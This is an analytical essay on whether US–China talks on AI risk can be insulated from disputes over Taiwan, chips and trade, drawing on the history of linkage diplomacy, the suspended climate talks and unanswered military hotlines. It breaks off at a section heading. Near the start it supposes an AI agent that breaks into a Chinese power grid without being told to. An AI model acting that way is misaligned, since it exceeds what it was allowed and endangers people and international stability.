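# Can US–China Talks on AI Risk Be Insulated from the Wider Rivalry?

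## What it would mean to insulate a channel between rivals

The United States and China are the two leading developers of AI, and since 2024 their governments have tried several ways of talking about its dangers. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the governments agreed on an official dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing the AI Dialogue, and on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Scholars and former officials from both countries have also met throughout this period.

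The two governments are also quarrelling about Taiwan, advanced chips, trade and espionage. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that in the weeks before a September 2026 summit, Washington accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models (training a new model on the answers of an existing one) and threatened sanctions. It also reports that Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook". Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing in May, and their White House summit on 24 September left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They will probably meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires in January 2027. Can a channel on AI risk keep working when one of these quarrels flares up?

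For some risks, insulation matters most when relations are at their worst. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid without being told to. In a calm month, Chinese officials might well believe a phone call explaining what had happened. During a standoff over Taiwan, they would have good reason to read the intrusion as the start of an attack, so the call would matter far more. An emergency line that had closed because of the standoff would be useless. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need a habit of talking before such a crisis. Other risks are slower. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practice on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. That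 exchange could probably stop for six months with little loss.

### Who talks, and what insulation would protect

Diplomats sort such meetings by who attends. In official talks, or Track 1, government representatives speak for their states. In Track 2 talks, scholars, scientists or former officials speak only for themselves. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join these unofficial participants.

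Insulating a channel, also called ring-fencing or compartmentalising, means arranging it so that disputes on other subjects do not stop it or take over its agenda. The term covers several protections, and a channel can have one without the others.

One way to insulate a channel is to keep some subjects off its agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to leave out open-source policy, access to American models, and US export controls, which limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

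Insulation can also mean protecting the schedule of meetings. Richard Haass, a veteran American diplomat, argued in June 2026 that meetings between US and Chinese officials should be routine rather than "news" (Nurmamat, 2026, *US-China talks need to be ‘institutionalised’ to ease tensions in AI era*). One practical reason to want this is that cancelling the ninth quarterly meeting of a working group sends a much weaker message than cancelling a high-profile meeting.

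Insulation also depends on who attends and where they meet. At Geneva, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Those delegations were going to discuss different things whatever the written agenda. The September 2026 exchanges on AI were even less separate, since they took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

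Finally, an insulated channel can survive a shock, meaning an event outside its subject, such as an arms sale or a new export control, that gives one side a reason to break off contact. Private funding can help. Two private foundations pay for the Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the dialogue has held twelve rounds since 2019, through a trade war and a crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

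Channels fail in four ways:

- **Suspension**, an announced decision to stop, usually as a protest: China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.
- **A call left unanswered**: China's defence minister declined to speak to the US defence secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.
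- **Lapse**, the end of a channel that nobody cancels but nobody reconvenes: the Geneva talks on AI met once.
- **An agenda taken over by other disputes**: at that one meeting China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions in AI, as RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) recounts from the Chinese summary.

A count of announced suspensions will therefore miss a good deal. Lapse in particular is cheap, since no official ever has to defend it.

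### Linkage: the case against insulating

The opposite policy is linkage, which makes progress or contact on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. Its best-known practitioners were President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who applied it to the Soviet Union. Nixon set out the approach two weeks after taking office, in a letter of 4 February 1969 to Secretary of State William Rogers (printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*). He rejected the previous administration's policy of seeking agreement wherever interests coincided and trying to insulate it "from the ups and downs of conflicts elsewhere". He allowed that this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges. On the great issues, however, he thought that confrontation in one place would sooner or later spoil cooperation in another, and he feared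 that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while giving no ground elsewhere. He wanted the timing of talks on strategic weapons to depend on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, and to keep open the option of having no talks at all.

This was a little generous to his predecessor. A government that believes in insulation can still give it up after a big enough shock, as the Johnson administration did when it put off strategic arms talks after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Moscow had been ready to open the talks on 30 September.

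The same volume records early objections to Nixon's approach. The Soviet chargé d'affaires told one of Nixon's aides that Moscow was highly sensitive to any hint that Washington was using one subject to "blackmail" it on another, although he expected it to accept simultaneous talks on several subjects. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador in Moscow, warned that tying the start of missile talks to political concessions might backfire, and had the impression that Nixon was inclined to agree. According to the talking points for Nixon's first meeting with the Soviet ambassador, the United States had "no preconditions", but nobody could hold useful arms talks while major crises festered.

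The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I* describes how Nixon and Kissinger tied progress on arms control to Soviet pressure on North Vietnam, a policy known as linkage. When North Vietnam launched an offensive in March 1972, largely with Soviet supplies, they decided to threaten to abort the coming Moscow summit. The summit still went ahead in May, and the two sides signed their first strategic arms limitation agreement there. The State Department's historians give linkage some of the credit for that agreement, but its effect on ending the war is much less clear. Both governments wanted the arms deal enough to proceed without a settlement in Vietnam.

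The White House also struggled to control linkage. Senator Henry Jackson wanted to make trade benefits for the Soviet Union conditional on Jewish emigration. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger writes that quiet diplomacy had raised emigration from 400 a year in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973 and had won a promise of 45,000, and that Jackson then asked for 100,000. Moscow rejected the emigration agreement in the winter of 1974–75, according to the Office of the Historian. Kissinger is not a neutral witness on Jackson, but the episode exposes a weakness of linkage, since the people who set the terms of a linked deal may not be the people responsible for keeping the channel open.

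### When adding an issue helps and when it wrecks a deal

Political scientists took up linkage a few years later and asked when it works. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, modelled it with simple games in which two states each choose between two courses of action. In what Stein calls threat-induced linkage, one state threatens harm on one issue unless the other state gives way on a different issue, and much depends on whether the other state believes the threat. In mutual linkage, both states would be worse off deciding separately, so each makes its restraint conditional on the other's. Suspending a dialogue in protest resembles threat-induced linkage, while a promise to exchange warnings, kept only as long as the other side keeps it, resembles mutual linkage.

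In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) examined why negotiators link issues at all and attributed much of it to changing knowledge. He distinguished tactical linkage, in which a party ties together unrelated issues to gain leverage, from substantive linkage, in which the parties come to understand that the issues belong together. By this test, tying AI safety to Taiwan is tactical, but tying it to chips is at least partly substantive, because the supply of advanced chips affects how capable a model a country can train. Keeping export controls off the agenda is therefore harder than it looks, since both delegations have to avoid a subject they know is relevant.

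*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that leave both sides better off than no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese safety commitments are worth 2 to the United States and −1 to China. China would refuse to make them on their own. Now add relief from export controls, worth 3 to China and −1 to the United States. The package leaves the United States 1 ahead and China 2 ahead, so both have reason to accept. If Washington instead values that relief at −4, the package leaves the United States 2 behind, and it would refuse.

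Now suppose a simple exchange of incident warnings is worth 1 to each side. The two governments could agree on it by itself, but if Beijing insists on tying it to chip relief that is a loss of 4 for Washington, the deal fails. So the argument for insulation is strongest for modest arrangements that already benefit both sides, and weakest for ambitious ones that require a sacrifice from one side, because a concession on another issue may be the only way to compensate that side.

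Once a deal is made, both sides must also have reason to keep it. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side could gain by cheating today but holds back because the other would punish it later. Lohmann let the punishment spread from one issue to another. Suppose that cheating on trade gains a government 5 now but loses it 4 in later trade cooperation, while cheating on an AI agreement gains 1 and loses 3. If the issues are kept separate, the government cheats on trade and honours the AI agreement. If cheating on either ends cooperation on both, cheating on both gains 6 and loses 7, so the government honours both. But if the gain from cheating on trade rises to 7, cheating on both gains 8 and still loses 7. The government then breaks the AI agreement too, though it would have kept it had the issues been separate. Linking punishments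 can therefore sustain more cooperation, but it can also spread a breakdown. Lohmann sets out conditions under which governments do better to delink issues, in that case their domestic and international dealings.

### Security framing

Security framing can close a channel even when nobody has decided to link it to other disputes. It means treating a subject as a matter of national security, so that sharing, travel and compromise on it become suspect. The idea draws on *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), in which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde shifted attention from threats themselves to the way people turn a subject into a security matter. They called this securitisation. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that it can happen in economic, environmental, political or societal affairs as well as military ones.

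Securitisation happens through speech. Someone with standing presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something an audience cares about, and tries to persuade that audience to treat the issue as beyond ordinary politics. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares this to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. If the audience agrees, extraordinary measures become acceptable.

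The case for talking about AI risk often rests on the claim that survival is at stake, which is also a strong reason for secrecy. Security services would most want to stop travel by the engineers who could explain a dangerous capability to the other side. Beijing has a related worry. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the 2026 talks that discussions of safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The column attributes this fear to Washington's habit of citing national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

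### Three answers in dispute

Some hold that insulation is possible and that AI needs it. The same column in Jewish World Review argues that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips." Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) add that the talks also serve US interests by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The Beijing summit of May 2026, where the leaders revived AI talks and left chip controls out, is weaker evidence for insulation than it seems, because a dispute is easy to leave out when neither side is pressing it. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the omission partly to Beijing's reduced urgency about relief from the controls.

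Others argue that insulation is impossible because one side treats the relationship as a whole and will withhold contact on any subject in response to an offence on another. They usually mean Beijing, though Washington did much the same to Moscow in 1968. Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, made the point more mildly after Geneva, writing that it is "impossible to fully compartmentalise" a dialogue on AI, which leaves room for partial success.

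Another objection is that insulation is undesirable even where it is possible, because linking issues gives a government leverage over its rival or gives the rival an incentive to cooperate. Nixon held this view. Its current form is a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should reject any such deal, in effect judging that easing the controls would hurt the United States more than the commitments would help it.

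### The eight cases

- **From October 2019:** unofficial expert exchanges on AI, including the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.
- **2021–2023:** climate talks, an open attempt to separate one subject from the rest of the relationship.
- **February 2023:** military crisis lines, put to the test by the balloon.
- **2023–2026:** nuclear arms talks, which China suspended over US arms sales to Taiwan.
- **May 2024:** the Geneva talks on AI risk.
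- **November 2024:** the leaders' statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and its successor.
- **September 2026:** the AI dialogue, held inside the trade talks.
- **September 2026:** the incident channel, meant for use in a crisis.

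## Climate talks, 2021–2023: an open attempt at separation

The climate talks are the clearest test of insulation, because Washington announced that it would attempt it and Beijing replied the next day that it would not go along. John Kerry, President Joe Biden's climate envoy and a former secretary of state, set out the American position on 27 January 2021, a week into the new administration. When a reporter asked how he would bring China to the table while relations were so rocky, Kerry called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize" (White House, 2021). China produced about 30% of the world's emissions and the United States about 15%, so the problem would remain even if the United States cut its own emissions to zero.

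Kerry also promised that American complaints about stolen intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea would "never be traded" for climate cooperation. He was responding to a worry at home. Brookings' *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy* had predicted that Beijing would agree to put climate at the centre of the relationship, then create the impression that it could deliver only if tensions eased elsewhere. Kerry therefore meant the separation to protect American positions in other disputes as much as to protect the climate talks. From Beijing's perspective, Washington wanted help on climate but had refused in advance to concede anything on the issues Beijing cared about.

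On 28 January, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian answered that China was ready to cooperate on climate, but that cooperation in particular areas was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021). He added that nobody should expect China's support while interfering in its domestic affairs.

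The separation seemed to work for a while. In April 2021 the two governments committed to tackling the climate crisis together, in a statement reproduced in *Full text of China-US joint statement on climate crisis* (Hou, 2021).

### The oasis and the desert

On 1 September 2021, Kerry spoke by video link with Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, while in Tianjin for further negotiations. According to the official Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too.

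Wang said relations had soured because the United States had miscalculated and come to see China as a threat and a rival, so Washington should repair them, starting with the demands Beijing had already made. He also wanted the two countries to cooperate at every level for mutual benefit, "instead of one-way traffic". Yang Jiechi, a more senior official, also blamed American interference for the state of relations when he spoke to Kerry the next day, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021).

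*U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (Stanway) reports that Kerry told reporters he had replied that "climate is not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon". In the Chinese account of the call, he also suggested that working together on climate could create openings on the other difficulties. So he hoped climate cooperation would help the wider relationship, without disputes elsewhere affecting the climate talks.

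Wang's oasis metaphor blurs a prediction that general hostility would end climate cooperation with a threat that Beijing would end it. The difference matters because climate talks stop only when a government decides to stop them. The prediction did badly at first, since the two countries issued another joint declaration two months later at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. But the warning was accurate about what Beijing might do after a serious enough offence.

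### August 2022: eight countermeasures

Pelosi, the House Speaker, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Beijing closed Kerry's channel over the trip, although Pelosi belonged to a different branch of government from his and the Biden administration had no power to forbid her from going. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) contains Beijing's full response, announced on 5 August.

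China **cancelled**:

1. talks between theatre commanders, the officers who run each side's regional commands;
2. defence policy coordination talks;
3. meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which deals with safety at sea.

It **suspended**:

4. cooperation on the repatriation of illegal immigrants;
5. legal assistance in criminal matters;
6. cooperation against transnational crime;
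7. counternarcotics cooperation;
8. talks on climate change.

So a single protest over Taiwan disrupted military contacts and cooperation on policing, drug enforcement and climate. The ministry did not explain why it cancelled some items and suspended others, though the military contacts took longer to resume.

Kerry again argued that climate should be kept separate from other disputes. In a statement quoted by E&E News, he said that climate was "not a bilateral issue, it's universal" and that suspending cooperation punished the world, developing countries above all. The Chinese embassy replied that "the US cannot represent the whole world", according to China Daily. It added that China had warned of major disruption if Pelosi visited Taiwan and that it would continue multilateral climate work. The last point was a fair one against Kerry, because Beijing had stopped climate talks only with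 Washington.

Later that month, Beijing said it would resume the talks only after Washington dispelled the "negative influence" of the visit, according to The Business Standard's *US must dispel Pelosi's 'negative influence' before climate talks*. Nobody could say what would satisfy this condition, so Beijing could declare it met whenever it liked.

### How contact came back

The two envoys stayed in some contact while the talks were suspended. Kerry's counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, who had known him for about 25 years, said they exchanged eight e-mails during the three-month suspension. Kerry had earlier described sending texts and e-mails that went unanswered. Both accounts come from a Bloomberg story, *US, China meet for climate talks as Xie says door is open*, carried by Air Freight News, and they are compatible if Xie answered only some messages or answered late. The e-mails were too few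 for much negotiation, but they made it easier to restart the talks.

The two envoys met informally at least three times in the first days of COP27, the UN climate conference held in Egypt in November 2022, according to *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman, 2022). Kerry said these were not formal negotiations. The envoys had to wait for their presidents before those could take place.

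Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November, 101 days after the suspension. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) says they agreed to let senior officials keep communicating on climate and other global problems. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says they agreed to work together for the success of COP27. Neither account mentions lifting a suspension, but Kerry and Xie promptly met for 45 minutes in the Chinese delegation's offices, Macau Daily Times reported. By 19 November, Xie had welcomed the return of formal talks and promised more of them in person, according to Agence France-Presse's *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks* (2022).

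The envoys met again on 11 January 2023 and agreed to stay in communication, according to The China Project's *China and U.S. climate envoys meet* (2023). A Chinese balloon then flew over the United States, which Li, in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, counts as a second disruption of the climate dialogues, although Beijing did not issue a list of suspended talks this time. Kerry did not arrive in Beijing for talks until 16 July 2023, 345 days after the suspension.

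A joint text took longer still. Kerry and Xie negotiated at Sunnylands, an estate in California, from 4 to 7 November, and the two governments published the result on 14 November 2023, a little over fifteen months after the suspension. Much of USC's *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023) revives earlier cooperation. The governments reaffirmed their two joint texts of 2021, agreed to restart an energy efficiency forum and their dialogues on energy policy, and decided to put into operation a working group on climate action in the 2020s. Some of the substance was new, including China's statement that its climate targets for 2035 would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Li still found no groundbreaking domestic commitment by either side, in contrast to the statements of the Obama years.

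Both restarts depended on a meeting of the presidents. Their meeting in Bali allowed the first, and the Sunnylands statement appeared the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, where they also agreed to hold talks on AI. Li describes the statement as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations before that summit. The climate channel closed when the relationship broke down and reopened when it recovered, much as Zhao and Wang had said it would.

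### Did Beijing choose climate because Washington valued it?

The list gives some support to this reading. Washington wanted China's help against synthetic opioids and blamed Beijing for failing to stop them reaching the United States, according to *China suspends cooperation with US on range of issues*, a CNN report carried by ABC17 News. The report also described climate as a major area of cooperation that had continued despite rising tensions. The list did not include trade and financial talks, where a rupture would have hurt China too.

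On the Chinese side, an unnamed expert gave China Daily a different explanation, saying that countries need political trust before they can cooperate and that Pelosi had damaged it, so other areas would inevitably be affected. If that were the only reason, the economic talks should have been affected too. The selection looks more like a government choosing protests whose consequences it could accept. However, no Chinese official said that climate was included because Americans cared about it, and with few working channels left in the relationship, climate might have been on almost any list.

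Suspending the talks gained Beijing little visible leverage over Taiwan, if that was its aim. According to the American account of the Bali meeting, Biden told Xi that US policy on Taiwan had not changed. The suspension did signal anger, because Beijing appeared to be giving up something valuable, and Kerry's public insistence on the talks' importance must have strengthened that signal.

### What the gap cost

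The suspension probably did little to slow emissions cuts, since neither country was making them as a favour to the other. A week later, the US House was about to approve the Inflation Reduction Act, the Biden administration's main climate law, as Georgetown's Earth Commons noted. *On China, US and Climate, Action, Not Talk Is Key* (Borenstein and Larson, 2022) reported that experts hoped measures already under way in both countries would matter more than the lost talks. While Kerry was in Beijing the following July, Xi told a conference that China must set the path and pace of its own climate effort (quoted in Bland, *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*).

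Later projections are consistent with this. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects China's energy-related emissions to peak before 2030 and then fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035 under its stated policies. That would be the largest absolute fall of any region, even though the US government has stopped asking China to cut emissions.

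The loss to joint work is harder to dismiss. Cooperation between the two countries in 2014 laid the ground for the Paris Agreement, and their declaration at Glasgow made the final deal there easier to reach. At COP27 they could not negotiate formally until more than a week into the conference. Both envoys had wanted to resume work on curbing methane and deforestation, but their working group took two years to start. The size of this loss is a guess, because we can't know what COP27 would have achieved if the talks had stayed open.

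### Official contact in 2026

The channel survived the Taiwan crisis and the balloon but not the change of government in Washington. The two governments were still holding climate talks on 8 and 9 May 2024, days before their Geneva meeting on AI (Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?*, 2024). In January 2025 the Trump administration cut ties to the Paris Agreement, abandoning past deals with Beijing (Mathiesen and Weise, *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void*, 2025). The formal exit followed on 27 January 2026 (CGTN, 2026). That November the United States stayed away from the annual UN climate conference for the second year running, although governors and members of Congress attended unofficially (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026).

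No official climate dialogue between the two countries appears to be operating now. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026) reported that the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 did not address climate and produced a Chinese promise to buy 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028. Belinda Schaepe, an analyst at a clean-air research centre, told Carbon Brief that Xi's silence on climate showed China was looking for climate partners elsewhere. Unofficial talks continue. A Track II dialogue on climate finance, founded in 2022, held its sixth session in New York in October, according to NCUSCR's *Inside the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Climate Finance and Energy Transition* (2026).

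Kerry had designed his separation to keep other disputes with China out of the climate talks, but it could not protect them from an American government that did not want to discuss climate. According to an Asia Society essay published while Kerry was still envoy, Beijing already seriously doubted that any American climate commitment would last, given the country's partisan divide.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

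A government cannot insulate talks on climate or AI by declaring them separate, because the other side can close them at any time. Kerry had a common interest with China, a counterpart he had known for decades and two signed joint texts, but none of these kept the climate talks open once Beijing wanted to protest. If Beijing comes to think that Washington would miss the AI talks more than China would, they will be an obvious choice the next time it suspends talks.

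In some ways climate was the easier case, because the envoys could at least agree on what success would look like. When China cuts its carbon emissions, the United States benefits too, but American officials may see a more capable Chinese model as a threat. Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official, said of the 2024 AI talks that "it's not about the meeting" and that success meant out-innovating China and setting the standards.

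But the climate talks could also be interrupted without much harm, which is not true of some of the work on AI risk. Each government has its own reasons to test its models and protect its power grid, so that work could continue through a suspension, much as emissions cuts did. An emergency warning, such as the call about an AI agent in a power grid, could not wait for the next summit. The climate envoys kept in touch with eight e-mails in three months, but a government under attack would need an answer within hours.

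## Military crisis lines: calls that went unanswered

Washington and Beijing already have lines for emergencies in which hours count, but in two well-known emergencies the Chinese side did not come to the phone. In 2001 nobody in Beijing was ready to speak, and in 2023 China's defence minister refused to. The difference matters for any line meant to carry warnings about AI, because better procedures can help officials be ready to answer but can't stop them from refusing.

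### The machinery

The US and Chinese leaders have had a direct line since 1998, and their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. On both, one government asks for a call and the other decides whether to take it, when, and who will speak. A call can therefore go unanswered even when the equipment works.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), signed in 1998, provides for meetings rather than calls. According to the South China Morning Post, it is meant to defuse tensions and avoid collisions at sea and in the air. The two defence ministries added rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), and officers at the MMCA meetings now review how each side has applied them.

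Beijing does sometimes talk when it is alarmed. A Crisis Communications Working Group first met in October 2020, by teleconference. The Star's *China-US tension* (2020) reports that the meeting took place days before the US presidential election, amid rumours that the Trump administration might attack islands claimed by China.

### Hainan, April 2001

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The damaged EP-3 headed for a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan. The EP-3's pilot, Shane Osborn, told The Wire China (2026) that the crew called on the emergency frequency for permission to land and got no answer. American diplomats never established whether the base had heard the calls.

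Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official for East Asia, described what followed in an oral history published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections. In Beijing time, the first day went roughly like this:

- **Morning:** The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the foreign ministry and found nobody. China apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations centre. It was Arbor Day, and Johnson later heard that most of the senior leaders, including President Jiang Zemin, were out of town planting trees.
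- **Around noon:** Washington knew that the plane had landed and that the crew were alive. CNN was leading with the story every half hour. The ministry had still not replied to the embassy, so the State Department put out a short statement. Chinese officials resented this and said the matter belonged at a much higher level.
- **Evening:** An assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, received Prueher, at 7 pm by Johnson's account and after about 9 pm by Prueher's own.

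The Los Angeles Times (2001) put the delay at almost half a day. Beijing had a position by the time of the meeting. Prueher recalls that Zhou accused the Americans of invading Chinese airspace, ramming the fighter and landing without permission, and demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher thinks Chinese officials want a plan before they talk to anybody. China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, was changing planes in Nice when he learned of the collision from China's ambassador to France.

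Communication was hardly quicker in the following days. The foreign ministry promised access to the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan refused it until late on 3 April, and the Americans concluded that the ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the military. When Jiang left for Latin America, the negotiation virtually stopped. Qian Qichen, a former foreign minister who was travelling with him, was "not available" to take a call from Colin Powell, the secretary of state. Prueher thought the foreign ministry was not conveying his views properly, so he went through two men close to Jiang he had once had tea with, one of them the president of the Bank of China.

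China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). They left after Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was sorry for the pilot's death and sorry that the base had not received the plane's call. Johnson thought the letter was not really an apology, but Tang wrote in his memoirs that it was, and that it met all of China's demands.

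President George W. Bush and his aides also discussed using the White House hotline on the first evening but held off because they thought it premature, according to a contemporary report relayed by Digital Journal. Their caution was understandable, since a call between presidents commits both before either knows what happened. But that makes a leaders' line hard to use in the first hours of an accident, when it would help most.

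### The balloon, February 2023

A Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023, and the public learned of it on 2 February, when it was over Montana. Washington called it a surveillance balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. On 3 February, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. The next afternoon, an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

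The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force.

Unlike in 2001, Beijing had received the request and had people available to answer it. Chinese diplomats protested to the American embassy that same weekend, and Blinken met Wang Yi in Munich two weeks later, so the refusal applied only to the military channel. Protest is the obvious explanation, but Wei may also have had nothing he was allowed to tell Austin if, as Biden said months later, Xi had not known the balloon was there.

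The refusal did no visible damage, because the balloon was already in the sea and neither side was about to fire on the other. But it was a bad sign, because such a line is meant for explaining one's intentions after using force.

### A minister under sanctions

In March 2023 General Li Shangfu replaced Wei. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian fighter aircraft and missile equipment. Li declined to meet Austin at a security conference in Singapore that June. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reports that Beijing made lifting the sanctions a precondition for restoring high-level military contact. Washington answered that the sanctions did not prevent the two men from meeting.

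Each side had a point. It was odd for Washington to ask Li for urgent talks between equals while keeping him under sanctions. But lifting the sanctions would have taught Beijing that it could win concessions by refusing to talk. This was a pure case of linkage, and neither government gave way. The obstacle disappeared in October 2023, when China dismissed Li for its own reasons.

Wei and Li, the two ministers who had turned Austin down, both later received suspended death sentences, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). An American who had spent years building a relationship with either man would have had to start again. That is a problem for any channel that depends on personal trust, as Prueher's did in 2001.

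### Who is allowed to answer

Protest does not explain every unanswered call. A senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Semafor that People's Liberation Army (PLA) officers of every rank need Beijing's approval for everything they say. The fellow therefore thought a hotline between the American Pacific command and the Chinese command facing Taiwan would be a positive but limited step. A Chinese officer who answered might be able to do little more than take a message.

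The defence minister has a similar problem. He handles much of the PLA's diplomacy but ranks below the vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. In 2021 Austin sought a call with one of those vice-chairmen, Xu Qiliang, and did not get it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Chinese media complained that Austin had ignored protocol by not asking for the minister. Carnegie found the silence perplexing, since the two governments had settled protocol disputes on other occasions, and blamed the general state of relations.

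Central control can also help in a crisis, because a system that requires approval to speak may also require it to shoot. Osborn says that after the collision the second Chinese pilot asked for permission to shoot down the EP-3, and his superiors refused. Admiral Dennis Blair, who then headed the US Pacific Command, thought the episode had a good effect because it showed Beijing how much trouble reckless junior people could cause.

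Changes in who holds authority have caused problems in Washington too. Prueher recalls that the Chinese privately offered to let the Americans fly the EP-3 home at the end of May. Responsibility then passed from Powell to Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, whose envoy tried to dictate terms, and nothing came of the offer.

### Do safety lines encourage risk-taking?

There is also a Chinese argument for leaving the phone unanswered. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to stop. A reliable crisis line makes those operations safer for the United States, which might then conduct more of them. On this view, not answering is a deterrent, because American commanders who know that nobody will pick up after a collision have a reason to stay further away.

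The argument rests on a real legal disagreement. The EP-3 was far outside China's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, but inside its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200. Johnson explains that China claims a right to refuse military activity in that zone, while the United States maintains that its aircraft may pass freely. For China, accepting rules about how two planes should behave when they meet seems like conceding that the American plane may be there. Li made a similar point in Singapore in 2023, when he said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to keep away.

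Chinese officials can also say they tried talking. Tang writes that American reconnaissance flights became more frequent and came closer from the second half of 2000, months before the collision, and that Washington "turned a deaf ear" to repeated protests.

The American reply is that silence raises the danger for both sides. Adam Smith, a Democratic congressman who led a delegation to Beijing in 2025, said it was dangerous not to communicate regularly because misunderstandings could grow into larger problems. *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025), an article in the US military magazine The Watch, quotes him and cites the Cold War precedent. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1967 the United States used it to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken for an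 attack.

Who is right depends on how much the line changes American behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a working line halves the chance of an encounter becoming a crisis. If the United States then flies twice as many missions, the total risk is unchanged and China faces more surveillance. If the number of missions barely changes, both sides are safer.

The limited evidence favours the American view. Closing most military contact in 2022 and 2023 did not stop American flights. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Cutting contact could still make an American president more careful when war is close, which a count of routine flights cannot measure. But it would do so by raising the risk of an accidental war, which China would also have to fight.

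### Contact since November 2023

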